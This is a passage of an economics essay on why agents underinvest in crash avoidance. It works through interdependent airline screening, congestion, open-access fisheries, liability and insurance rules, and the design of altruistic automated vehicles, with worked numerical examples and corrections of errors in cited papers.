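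The externality problem most similar to crashes is interdependent security, where one agent's lack of protection can undo another agent's precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced the problem using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen checked bags. Airlines don't usually screen bags that arrive from other airlines, so a bomb that one airline misses can destroy another's plane.

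A later paper with the same main title, *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), describes the Lockerbie bombing of December 1988. Terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb with an airline that had minimal security. The bag went through Frankfurt to London, where it was transferred to Pan Am flight 103, and the bomb exploded over Lockerbie in Scotland. Nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London, because staff at both airports assumed the airport of origin had done so.

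In the model, an airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of losing its own plane to a bomb it accepted, and a probability *q* of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. Losing a plane costs *L*. Screening costs *c* and removes both of these risks, but it doesn't protect the airline from the other's bags. A second bomb adds nothing to the loss of a plane that the first has already destroyed, so if neither airline screens, each has an expected loss of

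*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

Kunreuther and Heal's example sets *p* at 0.1, *q* at 0.2, *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 95. The table shows each airline's expected cost, with airline 1's first.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| **Airline 1 doesn't screen** | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, screening saves airline 1 an expected loss of 100, which is more than it costs. If airline 2 doesn't screen, screening saves airline 1 only 80, which is less than the cost. The saving is smaller because in a fifth of the cases where screening would have stopped a bomb, a bomb from the other airline destroys the plane anyway. So both airlines screening is an equilibrium, and so is neither screening. At other prices, the outcome depends on three thresholds: *pL*(1 − *q*), which is 80, *pL*, which is 100, and the loss of 280 that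 each airline bears when neither screens.

| Cost of screening | What self-interested airlines do | What is best for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 80 to 100 | Both screen or neither does | Both screen |
| 100 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

When screening costs between 100 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the corridor. If it costs 150, for example, each would rather pay for screening than lose 280, but each does better still by leaving the screening to the other.

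The working paper misprints the condition for two equilibria as *pL* < *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*), which no cost can satisfy. It should be *pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*, as it is a few pages later. The paper also describes *q* as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag once it has accepted one. The formulas are correct only if *q* is the overall chance of destroying the other airline's plane, which is how the 2004 paper defines it.

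An airline that doesn't screen faces an expected loss of 100 and imposes an expected loss of 200 on a rival that does. It bears a third of the harm, compared with half for each robot in the corridor. Screening is also worth more to an airline when the other screens, whereas slowing down was worth less to a robot when the other had already slowed. Slowing down partly protects a robot from a careless one, but screening doesn't protect an airline from a rival that doesn't screen.

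Some road precautions resemble screening. Good brakes keep a driver from hitting the car in front, but they don't stop the car behind. In dense traffic where many cars have bad brakes, a driver has less reason to pay for good ones, because someone else may well wreck their car anyway.

### From two agents to many

With *n* identical airlines, none of which screen, the expected loss that all the others impose on one that does is

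{1 − [1 − *q*/(*n* − 1)]^(*n* − 1)}*L*

For ten airlines this comes to about 183. The working paper gives 18.4 in one place and 18.6 in another, both about ten times too low. The error hardly affects the paper's conclusions, because an airline would screen on its own if screening cost less than 81.7, and the paper gives that threshold as 81.6.

The number of airlines matters so little because a bomb can destroy only one plane. An airline in a larger network receives bags from more airlines, but fewer from each. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, compare this to the children's game of pass the parcel. A computer virus can instead damage every machine it reaches, so the expected loss imposed on a protected computer is

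[1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)]*L*

That comes to 866 for ten computers. The table shows how little an agent would pay for protection if it expected nobody else to buy any.

| Number of agents | Most an airline would pay | Most a computer owner would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

If everyone else is protected, a computer owner would still pay up to 100 for protection, whatever the size of the network. At almost any price below 100, a large network can therefore be either fully protected or not protected at all, depending on what the owners expect one another to do.

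The 2003 paper also misstates the benefit of screening in a large network where airlines are certain to pass on their bombs. It gives the remaining benefit as 63% of what an isolated airline would get, but by the formula the airline loses 63% and keeps 37%.

A collision between two cars is like a bomb whose harm ends with the cars involved. Pile-ups and satellite debris are closer to a virus because they can keep causing harm. Fire falls in between. Heal's building insurer told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, damages the two floors above with smoke and flames, and damages the two below with water from the hoses.

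### Tipping

When care by one agent makes care more worthwhile for others, a change by a single agent can spread to all of them, which economists call *tipping*. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper gives an example with three airlines. If airline 1 or 2 doesn't screen, its bags have a 10% chance of destroying its own plane and a 10% chance of destroying a plane at each of the other airlines. Airline 3 handles more dangerous traffic, so if it doesn't screen, the chances are 20% for its own plane and 30% for a plane at each of the others. As before, losing a plane costs 1,000.

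| | Airlines 1 and 2 (each) | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if no other airline screens | 63 | 162 |
| Value of screening if only airline 3 screens | 90 | |
| Expected cost if no airline screens | 433 | 352 |
| Expected cost if all screen | 85 | 200 |

At first no airline screens, because screening costs each one more than it gains. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, the value of screening to the other two rises from 63 to 90. That is more than the 85 it costs them, so they start screening too, and all three end up better off. Airline 3 then has no reason to stop, since screening is now worth exactly what it costs.

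Airline 3 would lose 38 by being the only one to screen, so a payment of slightly more than that would also start the process. Airlines 1 and 2 each gain 348 and could afford it. The change can also spread in stages, which Heal and Kunreuther call *cascading*. If airline 2's screening cost were 95 instead of 85, it would not follow airline 3 directly. But airline 1 would, and once both were screening, it would be worth 100 to airline 2 to screen, so it would join them.

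Heal and Kunreuther also conclude that the smallest group able to tip the rest is the cheapest to persuade. Their proof shows only that the cheapest group needs all its members to tip the rest. Suppose screening costs only 75 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 can still tip the others on its own and would need a payment of 37. But airlines 1 and 2 can together tip airline 3, and they would need only 12 each, or 24 in total.

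Tipping doesn't work when one agent's care makes care less worthwhile for the others. A fully effective vaccine protects people whatever their neighbours do, but they need it less as more of their neighbours get vaccinated. Screening would have the same effect if it also covered transferred bags, as it did at the Israeli airline El Al. In the two-airline example, such complete screening would be worth 280 to an airline if the other didn't screen, but only 100 if it did. At any cost between those figures, only one of the two airlines would screen.

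The corridor is more like this, so persuading one robot to slow down wouldn't lead the other to slow down too. Tipping is more likely with precautions that work only when both sides have them, such as the radios. A company that runs most of the robots in a building could make radios worthwhile for everyone else by installing them in its own robots first.

The same difference affects who takes care in a network. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) studies agents who know how many others they are connected to, but not who those others are. When protection covers every source of risk, as a vaccine does, the best-connected agents buy it and the rest free-ride on them. When it covers only an agent's own failures, as airport security does, the least-connected agents buy it, because the best-connected face so much risk from others that their own precautions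 help them little. Leduc and Momot consider this inefficient, since the best-connected agents are also the most likely to pass failures on.

Burglar alarms can even lead people to take too much care. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible alarm diverts burglars to other houses. If a burglar picks one of ten houses at random, an alarm on one cuts its risk from 10% to zero and raises each of the others' from 10% to 11.1%, so the number of burglaries doesn't change. A hidden tracking device in a car can protect other owners too, because thieves can't tell which cars have one and may steal fewer cars altogether. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt in which buyers of one such device, LoJack, got less than 10% of its total benefit. Slowing down to avoid a crash is more like installing the hidden device, because it doesn't divert the crash to someone else, though the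 driver gets a much larger share of the benefit.

### Two roads

The usual model of congestion comes from a passage that Pigou included in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* but later dropped. He imagined two roads between the same places. Left alone, drivers would spread out until driving a cart was equally troublesome on both. But moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly help the drivers who stayed and hardly slow anyone else.

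McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, explains that Pigou used his road example to argue that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much, not to illustrate externalities. His argument was wrong as a general claim. The economist Frank Knight objected in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge an efficient toll, and Pigou left the example out of later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s as a model of traffic.

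In the usual modern version, a wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that this is the upper limit, mentioned earlier, for every network where delay rises in a straight line with traffic.

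If a road takes *ℓ*(*x*) hours, one more driver adds a total travel time of

*ℓ*(*x*) + *xℓ*′(*x*)

The first term is the driver's own travel time, and the second is the delay the driver causes everyone else. On the narrow road both terms equal *x*, so each driver counts half of what the trip adds to total travel time, as in two-car collisions. If the travel time were *x*², the second term would be 2*x*² and drivers would count only a third, as they do when a crash requires three cars.

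Knight's argument also works in this example. Suppose the owner of the narrow road charges a toll worth *t* hours of a driver's time. Drivers use the road until *x* + *t* = 1, when the two roads are equally attractive. The owner earns *tx*, or *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is one half. That is also the best division of the traffic. The owner keeps the whole gain, and the drivers don't benefit, because those on the narrow road now spend half an hour traveling and pay a toll worth another half hour.

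Congestion is simpler to price than crashes, because a car delays others just by being on the road. A corridor's owner could charge for each robot, as a toll does for each car, but the fee wouldn't make the robots slow down.

A new road can make every driver's trip longer, just as the airbags made both agents worse off. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a network, devised by Dietrich Braess, in which every trip takes an hour and a half. Adding a link that takes no time to cross draws everyone onto the two roads that slow down with traffic, and every trip then takes two hours.

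### An open-access fishery

A fishery that anyone may enter is the standard example of the *tragedy of the commons*, in which people overuse something that nobody owns. Suppose *B* boats fish in a lake, each brings in a catch worth *a* − *bB*, and running a boat costs *w*. People keep adding boats until a catch is worth no more than the cost of making it, which happens when

*B* = (*a* − *w*)/*b*

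Total profit is highest with half as many boats as free entry produces. Suppose *a* is 100, *b* is 1 and *w* is 20. Free entry then leads to 80 boats and no profit. With 40 boats, each catch is worth 60 and total profit is 1,600. A forty-first boat would earn its owner 39 and cost the other owners a total of 40.

Each boat's fishing reduces the other boats' combined catch by as much as their fishing reduces its own. Each owner therefore counts half of the loss from crowding, the same share of the harm that an agent counts in the two-agent crash model. Yet self-interest destroys the whole gain from the fishery, while self-interested care achieved three-quarters of the possible saving in the crash example. The agents there took half the optimal amount of care, which got them part of the way to the optimum. Boat owners start from an empty lake, pass the optimum at 40 boats, and keep adding boats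 until there are 80.

Too many satellites or too much driving is a problem of this second kind. The number of owners also matters. If *k* equal companies share the lake, they run *k*/(*k* + 1) times as many boats as under free entry, and together earn 4*k*/(*k* + 1)² of the maximum total profit. That is 89% for two companies and 33% for ten. The earlier orbit example has the same structure, so two companies launched 667 satellites when free entry led to 1,000. Care in two-car crashes doesn't worsen like this as the number of drivers grows.

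### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

Safety is a *public good* when everyone in a group benefits from it, no matter who provided it. Agents then have a reason to *free-ride* by leaving the effort to others. Varian adds a third kind of system to the total-effort and weakest-link systems described earlier. In this kind, safety depends only on the highest effort any agent makes. All three come from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer.

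Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, put the three cases into one formula for computer security. Each of *N* agents chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and full effort costs *b*. An attack comes with probability *p* and costs each agent *L*. If *H* is the group's level of protection, each agent has an expected cost of

*pL*(1 − *H*) + *be*

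| What safety depends on | *H* | A similar precaution against crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The average effort | Both drivers slow down |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Both vehicles need a working radio |
| Best effort | The highest effort | One robot waits for the other |

Suppose *pL* is 100 and *b* is 30. When safety depends on total effort, an agent's own effort reduces its loss by only 100/*N*. With two agents that is 50 and with three it is 33, both more than 30, so every agent makes the effort. With four it is only 25, so none of them does, and each bears a loss of 100 that they could all have avoided for 30 each.

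Varian's model gives a related result when effort becomes less effective as total effort rises. Identical agents make the same total effort regardless of their number, even though the best total rises with each additional agent a failure would harm. A crash that could harm ten agents would then be as likely as one that could harm two.

When safety depends on the weakest link, a larger group doesn't tempt agents to free-ride. If everyone else makes a full effort, an agent that makes none saves 30 but loses 100. The danger is that agents stop trusting one another to make the effort. Grossklags and colleagues let agents choose *self-insurance* instead, which reduces an agent's own loss but protects nobody else. A backup of the agent's files is one example, and an airbag does much the same in a crash.

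Suppose a backup costs 60 and prevents the whole loss of 100. If everyone makes the full effort, they pay 30 each and nobody needs a backup. Now suppose each of the others has a 1% chance of making no effort. The expected cost of making the effort is then 30 plus 100 times the chance that at least one of them fails to do so. With 36 others, that chance is just over 30%, so an agent does better to buy a backup and make no effort. Once some agents do this, the rest have no reason to make an effort either. Grossklags and colleagues warn that in a large group the slightest rumour of one defection can have this effect.

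Differences between agents also matter more in large groups. If effort is easier for some agents than for others, a larger group is more likely to include both an agent who finds it very easy and one who finds it very hard. Varian finds that larger groups are therefore safer when safety depends on total effort, because the agent who finds effort easiest does the work, and less safe when safety depends on the weakest link. For example, a long convoy of lorries driving close together is likely to include at least one with badly maintained brakes.

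When safety depends only on the agent who makes the most effort, one agent's effort is enough and the others' is wasted. Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium in which identical agents all do the same thing and protect the group. If the agents all choose at once, they may switch back and forth between all protecting and none protecting. But one agent protecting everyone else is an equilibrium, provided the others know who that agent is.

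Two robots can crash because neither knows which of them should wait. Suppose they are certain to collide unless at least one waits, waiting costs a robot 30, and a collision costs each of them 100. If one always waits and the other always goes, they never crash and the total cost is 30. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each waits 70% of the time. Going ahead then has a 30% chance of costing 100, so its expected cost is the same as that of waiting. The robots collide 9% of the time, both wait 49% of the time, and the expected total cost doubles to 60.

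### The problems side by side

In the table below, care includes restraint, such as keeping a boat in port or taking the slower road. *Miscoordination* means the agents have reached an equilibrium when a better one was available, or have failed to settle who should act.

| Problem | Who is harmed | Share of the harm the agent bears | Effect of others' care on its own incentive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
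| Crash between two similar agents | Both agents, sometimes bystanders | Half, or less with bystanders | Usually weakens it, but can strengthen it | Free-riding |
| Unscreened baggage | The airline or another airline | A third in the example | Strengthens it | Miscoordination at a cost of 80 to 100, free-riding at 100 to 280 |
| Congestion | Everyone on the road | Half if delay is proportional to traffic | Weakens it | Free-riding |
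| Open-access fishery | Everyone who fishes | Half of the loss from crowding | Weakens it | Free-riding |
| Total effort | The whole group | 1/*N* | Weakens it, or has no effect | Free-riding |
| Weakest link | The whole group | 1/*N* | Strengthens it | Miscoordination |
| Best effort | The whole group | 1/*N* | Weakens it | Free-riding and miscoordination |

Crashes don't fit into a single category. How carefully agents move is usually a total-effort problem between two parties, while how much they move is a commons problem. Avoiding a crash becomes a weakest-link problem when it depends on radios, and a best-effort problem in a corridor too narrow for two. A remedy therefore has to suit the particular precaution. Assuring drivers that others are careful may encourage them to use radios, but it can also make them drive faster.

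The share of the harm that an agent bears also doesn't determine how bad the outcome is. In a weakest-link problem, each agent bears only 1/*N* of the harm, yet identical agents can still reach the optimum.

### Being in the crash

An agent that causes a crash normally bears some of the harm, because the agent or its property is in the crash. This reduces the externality but doesn't remove it. By contrast, a factory owner who lives far away bears none of the harm from the factory's smoke.

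In the two-agent example, suppose the total loss from a crash stays at 200, but each agent counts only a share *s* of it. Each then chooses a care level of 0.04*s*, and together they achieve a fraction 1 − (1 − *s*)² of the possible saving in social cost.

| Share of the harm each agent counts | Care taken by each | Chance of a crash | Part of the possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 0 |
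| One-tenth | 0.004 | 9.2% | 19% |
| One-third | 0.013 | 7.3% | 56% |
| Half | 0.02 | 6% | 75% |
| All | 0.04 | 2% | 100% |

Self-interested agents who each bear half the harm from a crash do much better than the distant factory owner would. But they prevent only half the crashes they should, because the chance of a crash falls in proportion to the share of the harm they count.

However, the parties to a crash don't necessarily share the harm equally. Without liability or concern for others, the lorry driver at the narrow bridge would be in the top row of the table, where a crash differs little from factory smoke. Debris moves satellite owners closer to that row too.

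## What can make an agent count the whole loss?

An agent takes the right amount of care when its own loss from a crash would equal the total loss to everyone. A crash in the two-agent example destroys 200 in total, so each agent must stand to lose 200 instead of 100. This doesn't have to make the agents poorer. Only the effect of an agent's choices on its costs matters, so a government could collect money after crashes and return it in equal yearly payments.

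### Why sharing out the loss is not enough

Liability law can move losses from one agent to the other, but their combined loss is still 200. If agent 1 bears a fixed share *s* of the loss and agent 2 bears the rest, agent 1 chooses a care level of 0.04*s* and agent 2 chooses 0.04(1 − *s*).

| Agent 1's share of the loss | Care by agent 1 | Care by agent 2 | Chance of a crash | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
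| Half | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6% | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 0.03 | 0.01 | 6% | 14.5 |
| All | 0.04 | 0 | 6% | 16 |
| Social optimum | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2% | 12 |

The chance of a crash is 6% however the agents divide the loss, because agent 2 reduces its care by exactly as much as agent 1 increases its own. Unequal shares only increase the total burden of taking that care, since each further unit burdens an agent more than the one before. Making one agent fully liable is therefore worse than letting each bear its own loss.

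The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general result of this kind in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for teams that share their income when nobody can observe how hard each member works. A member makes the best effort for the team only if it receives all the extra income its effort brings in. But if the members share exactly what the team earns, an extra dollar of income raises their total pay by only one dollar, so it can't raise each member's pay by a dollar. Similarly, two agents who share a loss of 200 can't each lose 200.

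Holmström's argument no longer applies if an outsider collects the difference, as corrective charges require, or if somebody can observe what each agent did, as fault rules require.

### Making the shares depend on care

Suppose the law requires care of 0.04. If only one agent takes less, it pays for both agents' losses. Otherwise each agent bears its own loss. The table shows one agent's expected cost.

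| This agent's care | Other agent takes 0.04 | Other agent takes 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 | 4 |
| Just under 0.04 | About 8 | About 8 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 7 |

If both agents comply, each pays 4 for care and expects to lose 2. An agent that falls just short saves almost nothing on care but becomes responsible for the other's loss too, which adds 2 to its expected cost. Complying is also cheaper when the other agent is careless, because the careless agent then pays for both losses. The rule therefore gives both agents a reason to take the optimal level of care, even though together they still pay only 200 after a crash.

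*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) cites a proof by Jain and Singh (2002) that a liability rule leads both sides to take the best level of care only if the rule depends on negligence.

The court has to know the right level of care. If it required only 0.03, both agents would take exactly that, and the social cost would be 12.5. If the standard is too strict, agents may not comply. Complying with a standard of 0.05 would cost an agent 6.25, but if its partner complied, the agent could reduce its expected cost to 6 by taking 0.04 and paying for every crash.

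The court also has to know what the agents did. A data recorder can show how fast a car was going, but not whether its driver was thinking about work. When care leaves no trace, the agent still counts only the share of the loss it expects to bear.

### Too many trips and the wrong vehicles

A fault rule that produces perfect care can still lead to too much travel. Suppose agent 1 would gain 8 from a trip on which it would meet agent 2, and each would choose a care level of 0.04. The trip would cost agent 1 6, so it goes. But agent 2 would also spend 4 on care and expect to lose 2, and it would avoid both if agent 1 stayed at home. The trip therefore costs the two agents 12 in total, which is more than the 8 it is worth.

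Changing who pays doesn't solve this. If agent 1 had to pay for both losses even when it was careful, its trip would cost it 8. But agent 2 would then pay only for its own care, so it would make any trip worth more than 4. Shavell's 1980 article shows that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic find the same weakness in contributory negligence, comparative negligence and no-fault rules, which only divide the cost of an accident among the drivers involved and their insurers.

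Liability rules also affect which vehicles people buy. Flåm and Wolfstetter (2010), in *On Liability Insurance for Automobiles*, imagine a single Mercedes among Trabants, the cheap two-cylinder cars of East Germany. The Mercedes driver never causes an accident, but anyone who hits the Mercedes faces an enormous repair bill. If the driver at fault pays for all the damage, the owner of the Mercedes needs no liability cover, while everyone else's premiums rise. Flåm and Wolfstetter also replace the Mercedes with a heavy sport utility vehicle that destroys whatever it hits without being damaged. If each driver pays only for their own car, the owner of the sport utility vehicle pays nothing for the cars it destroys.

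They suggest a compromise in which the driver at fault would pay for their own damage and part of the other driver's, in proportion to the value or weight of the two vehicles. If a car worth 5,000 hit one worth 45,000, its driver would pay a tenth of the damage to the expensive car. (The printed formula mixes up the two cars' labels in the victim's part, but the intention is clear.) This would give people a reason not to buy fragile luxury cars, but it would also give the driver of the cheap car less reason to avoid hitting one. The compromise still divides a single loss, so it can't make both drivers face all of it.

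### Charging for crashes and for trips

Suppose each agent in a crash bears its own loss of 100 and pays another 100 to the government. Each now loses 200, so both choose care of 0.04 and the chance of a crash falls to 2%. Each agent pays 4 for care and expects to lose 2 in damage and 2 in charges. If the government returns the charges in equal payments, each agent's expected cost is 6, as at the optimum.

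The money must go to an outsider, because if each agent paid its 100 to the other, the payments would cancel out and both would go back to care of 0.02. Vickrey's proposed penalty, equal to the other driver's damage, follows the same logic. According to Di and colleagues, Shavell (2019) argued for what amounts to a tax on accidents once automated vehicles have taken over the roads.

Such a charge would give both agents a reason to hide a crash, since each would save 100 by driving away. By contrast, a driver whose loss somebody else will pay for has a reason to report it. Many drivers also couldn't afford a charge equal to the value of a life. They might insure against it, but they would then have little reason to be careful unless the insurer observed how they drive.

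A charge on crashes also doesn't fully correct the number of trips. Suppose a rule already ensures care of 0.04. The table shows what one more trip costs the agent that makes it.

| How the agent pays | Cost of one more trip to the agent |
|---|---|
| Own care, with a fixed yearly insurance premium | 4 |
| Own care, with a premium of 2 for each trip | 6 |
| The same, plus a tax equal to the premium | 8 |
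| The same, plus a charge for the other agent's care | 12 |

Insurance priced by the mile corresponds to the second row, because it makes drivers pay for the crash losses they expect to have themselves. The tax adds the losses they expect others to have. Only the last row also includes the effort others make to avoid crashes. If that effort is left out, the agent would still make a trip worth 9.

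Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimate the driving externality from insurance costs, so their estimates leave out the effort of avoiding accidents, such as the strain of concentrating on a crowded highway. They also leave out the delays that accidents cause.

A single price per mile is also crude. If the danger to others rises with traffic density, one rate for a whole state charges too much on empty roads and too little on crowded ones. A petrol tax has the same problem, and the amount a driver pays per mile also depends on the car's fuel economy. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic give estimates for an average driver, and expect a tax that reflected differences between drivers to do more good than their figures imply. But tying a charge more closely to where, when and how people drive requires more information about their movements.

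### What insurance can add

Insurance doesn't remove the externality even when insurers know exactly how careful each customer is. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show this in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* for two neighbours. A fire in one home always spreads to the other and costs each owner *L*. Each owner can pay to lower the chance *p* of starting a fire. Insurers observe these precautions and charge premiums that exactly match the risk, so both owners buy full cover.

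If an owner lowers *p* slightly, the owner's expected loss falls by (1 − *p*)*L* for each unit of reduction. The factor 1 − *p* appears because prevention saves nothing if the neighbour starts a fire anyway. The neighbour's expected loss falls by the same amount. The owner's premium reflects only the owner's saving, so the owner counts half the benefit and protects too little.

Kunreuther and Muermann consider *at-fault* cover, under which an owner's policy also pays for damage to the neighbour's home from a fire that the owner started. The owner's saving is then (2 − *p*)*L*, slightly more than the correct 2(1 − *p*)*L*. The difference comes from the case where both homes catch fire separately and each owner's policy pays for that owner's home. If one owner had prevented their fire, their policy would have paid *L* less, but the total damage would have been the same because the other fire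 would still have destroyed both homes.

With a loss of 100, the incentives compare as follows.

| Chance of starting a fire | Incentive with ordinary cover | Correct incentive | Incentive with at-fault cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 190 | 195 |
| 30% | 70 | 140 | 170 |
| 60% | 40 | 80 | 140 |

At-fault cover is nearly right for rare losses and far too strong for common ones. The chance of a crash on any one trip is small, which favours at-fault cover on roads. But Kunreuther and Muermann note that it can be hard to establish who caused a loss. This is harder for a collision between two moving cars than for a fire that began in one kitchen.

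A *deductible*, the part of a loss that the policy doesn't pay, has a more limited effect, because it can make an agent bear its own loss again but not the other agent's. Suppose the agents in the two-agent example buy insurance from companies that can't observe their care. With full cover they take no care, and the chance of a crash is 10%. A deductible of 50 raises each agent's care to 0.01. Even a deductible of 100, which amounts to no insurance, raises it only to 0.02.

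In Kunreuther and Muermann's model the premium already rewards protection, so a deductible works only because people dislike risk. An owner who would bear part of a loss has an extra reason to avoid it. A small deductible makes the owners better off if

(1 − *p*)²*L* > [1 − (1 − *p*)²]*γ*″

where *γ*″ measures how quickly protection becomes more expensive. Suppose the loss is 100 and *γ*″ is 500. If the owners start with a 24% risk of fire, they cut it to 5% on their own, and a small deductible would help. If they start at 30%, they cut it only to 12.5%, and the risk they would have to bear outweighs the benefit of the extra protection. A regulator would also have to enforce the deductible, because any insurer that offered full cover would attract everyone else's customers.

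An insurer that covers both parties has a better reason to demand care. It would lose 200 from a crash in the two-agent example, so it would gain by rewarding care of up to 0.04. Kunreuther and Muermann cite a study of Swiss buildings insurance by von Ungern-Sternberg (1996). Public monopolies insured buildings in 19 cantons, and private companies competed in the other seven. The monopolies charged 70% lower premiums, spent substantially more on preventing fires, and had much less damage. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from insuring whole neighbourhoods, since a public monopoly differs from a private company in other ways.

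### Liability when some cars drive themselves

Di and colleagues extend the fault rule to roads that people share with automated cars. In their model, a lawmaker sets a required level of care for each kind of vehicle. A single manufacturer then decides how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive. The drivers know which kind of vehicle they are meeting, so they can take a different level of care around an automated car than around one driven by a person.

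The rule has no threshold. If two vehicles take care *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the law requires *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the first pays a share

(*σ*₁/*c*₁) / (*σ*₁/*c*₁ + *σ*₂/*c*₂)

of the total loss. If the standards are equal and a driver takes half as much care as the automated car, the driver pays two-thirds. More care thus reduces the expected loss and also leaves the other side with more of it. With the numbers in the base case of the paper, each of two human drivers who meet counts about 87% of what extra care would save them both, compared with half under an equal split.

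In that base case, people drive less carefully around an automated car than around another human driver. As automated cars become more common, the manufacturer fits better sensors and people take even less care around them. This reverses slightly once automated cars make up more than about 70% of traffic. Crashes and social cost still fall as automated cars spread, so drivers' reduced care cancels only part of the benefit.

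The result depends on the manufacturer's priorities. When Di and colleagues gave much more weight to the cost of sensors, the automated cars became less careful than people. Crashes and social cost then rose with the share of automated cars until that share reached about 40%.

The lawmaker in the model can also adjust the standards to minimise social cost. The best policy is stricter with human drivers while they are in the majority, and stricter with automated cars afterwards. Compared with equal standards, this reduces social cost slightly but slightly increases crashes while automated cars are in the minority. Crashes can rise while social cost falls because social cost also includes what people spend on care.

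These are numerical examples, and one of the figures behind them is wrong. Di and colleagues fitted human driving to a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, a rate of 0.008, but they give the rate as 0.08, and their base case produces a rate close to that. For automated cars they use a rate of 0.0027, but even with the greatest care possible in the base case, these cars have a crash rate of about 0.02 per encounter. Crashes are therefore several times as common in the model as in the recorded data, for both human drivers and automated cars, so the model's crash rates aren't predictions for real roads.

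Di and colleagues also describe work by Friedman and Talley (2019), who asked how accident law should adapt when drivers and manufacturers can all take precautions. Friedman and Talley found that no-fault rules, strict liability and several kinds of negligence rule could all be efficient. The choice between them may then depend on what courts can observe and how the rules affect the amount of driving.

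### Agents that count other people's losses

A designer can change what an agent tries to minimise without changing the law. If an agent in the two-agent example adds the other agent's cost, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own, it chooses care of 0.02(1 + *w*).

| Weight on the other's cost | Chance of a crash | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 6% | 7 | 7 | 14 |
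| Both 0.5 | 4% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Both 1 | 2% | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Agent 1 has 1, agent 2 has 0 | 4% | 8 | 5 | 13 |

A weight of one half achieves three-quarters of the possible saving. But a lone altruist has a cost of 8, while its selfish partner has a cost of 5. Someone buying an automated car would prefer the selfish version, because it would lower their cost by 1 whatever other people had bought. Buyers therefore face the prisoner's dilemma that drivers faced on the road. A manufacturer that offered only altruistic cars might lose customers, so a standard for every car would probably have to come from a regulator.

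A lone altruist can even make the total worse. Take the earlier formula, in which the chance of a crash is 0.1 × e^(−*X*), where *X* is total care. Suppose a crash costs each agent 100, and a unit of care costs 1.8 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2.

| | Care by agent 1 | Care by agent 2 | Chance of a crash | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 | 2.30 | 1% | 4.30 |
| Only agent 1 counts both losses | 2.41 | 0 | 0.9% | 6.13 |
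| Both count both losses | 0 | 3.00 | 0.5% | 4.00 |

When only agent 1 becomes altruistic, it takes so much care that agent 2 stops taking any. The agents crash slightly less often, but agent 1's care is more expensive than agent 2's, and the social cost rises by over 40%. If agent 2 also becomes altruistic, it takes all the care and they reach the optimum.

### Evidence from traffic delays

Researchers have studied altruistic vehicles mostly in models of congestion, which measure delay rather than crashes. The models are still relevant to crashes, because in both cases good intentions can fail when other drivers respond to what the altruistic driver does.

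Altruists can get stuck in a bad convention. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) consider congestion games in which costs rise linearly with use. The price of anarchy can reach 2.5 if every agent is selfish and 3 if every agent minimises the total cost. Even the best possible objective for agents that decide alone lowers this worst case only to about 2.01. These figures describe the worst game of this kind, so they don't imply that altruism usually does harm.

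The wider corridor shows how this can happen. Both robots keep left at a total cost of 3, although keeping right would cost them only 2. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up on the same side and the total is 5.5. A selfish robot switches to the right once it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will keep right. An altruistic robot also counts the other's cost from a mismatch, so it is more reluctant to leave the worse convention and switches only if that chance is more than five in twelve.

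The two robots would switch at once if they could decide together. Ferguson and colleagues find the same in their models, where groups of up to *k* agents choose jointly to reduce the total loss across all agents. The guaranteed outcome improves as *k* increases, and the agents reach the optimum when the group includes everyone.

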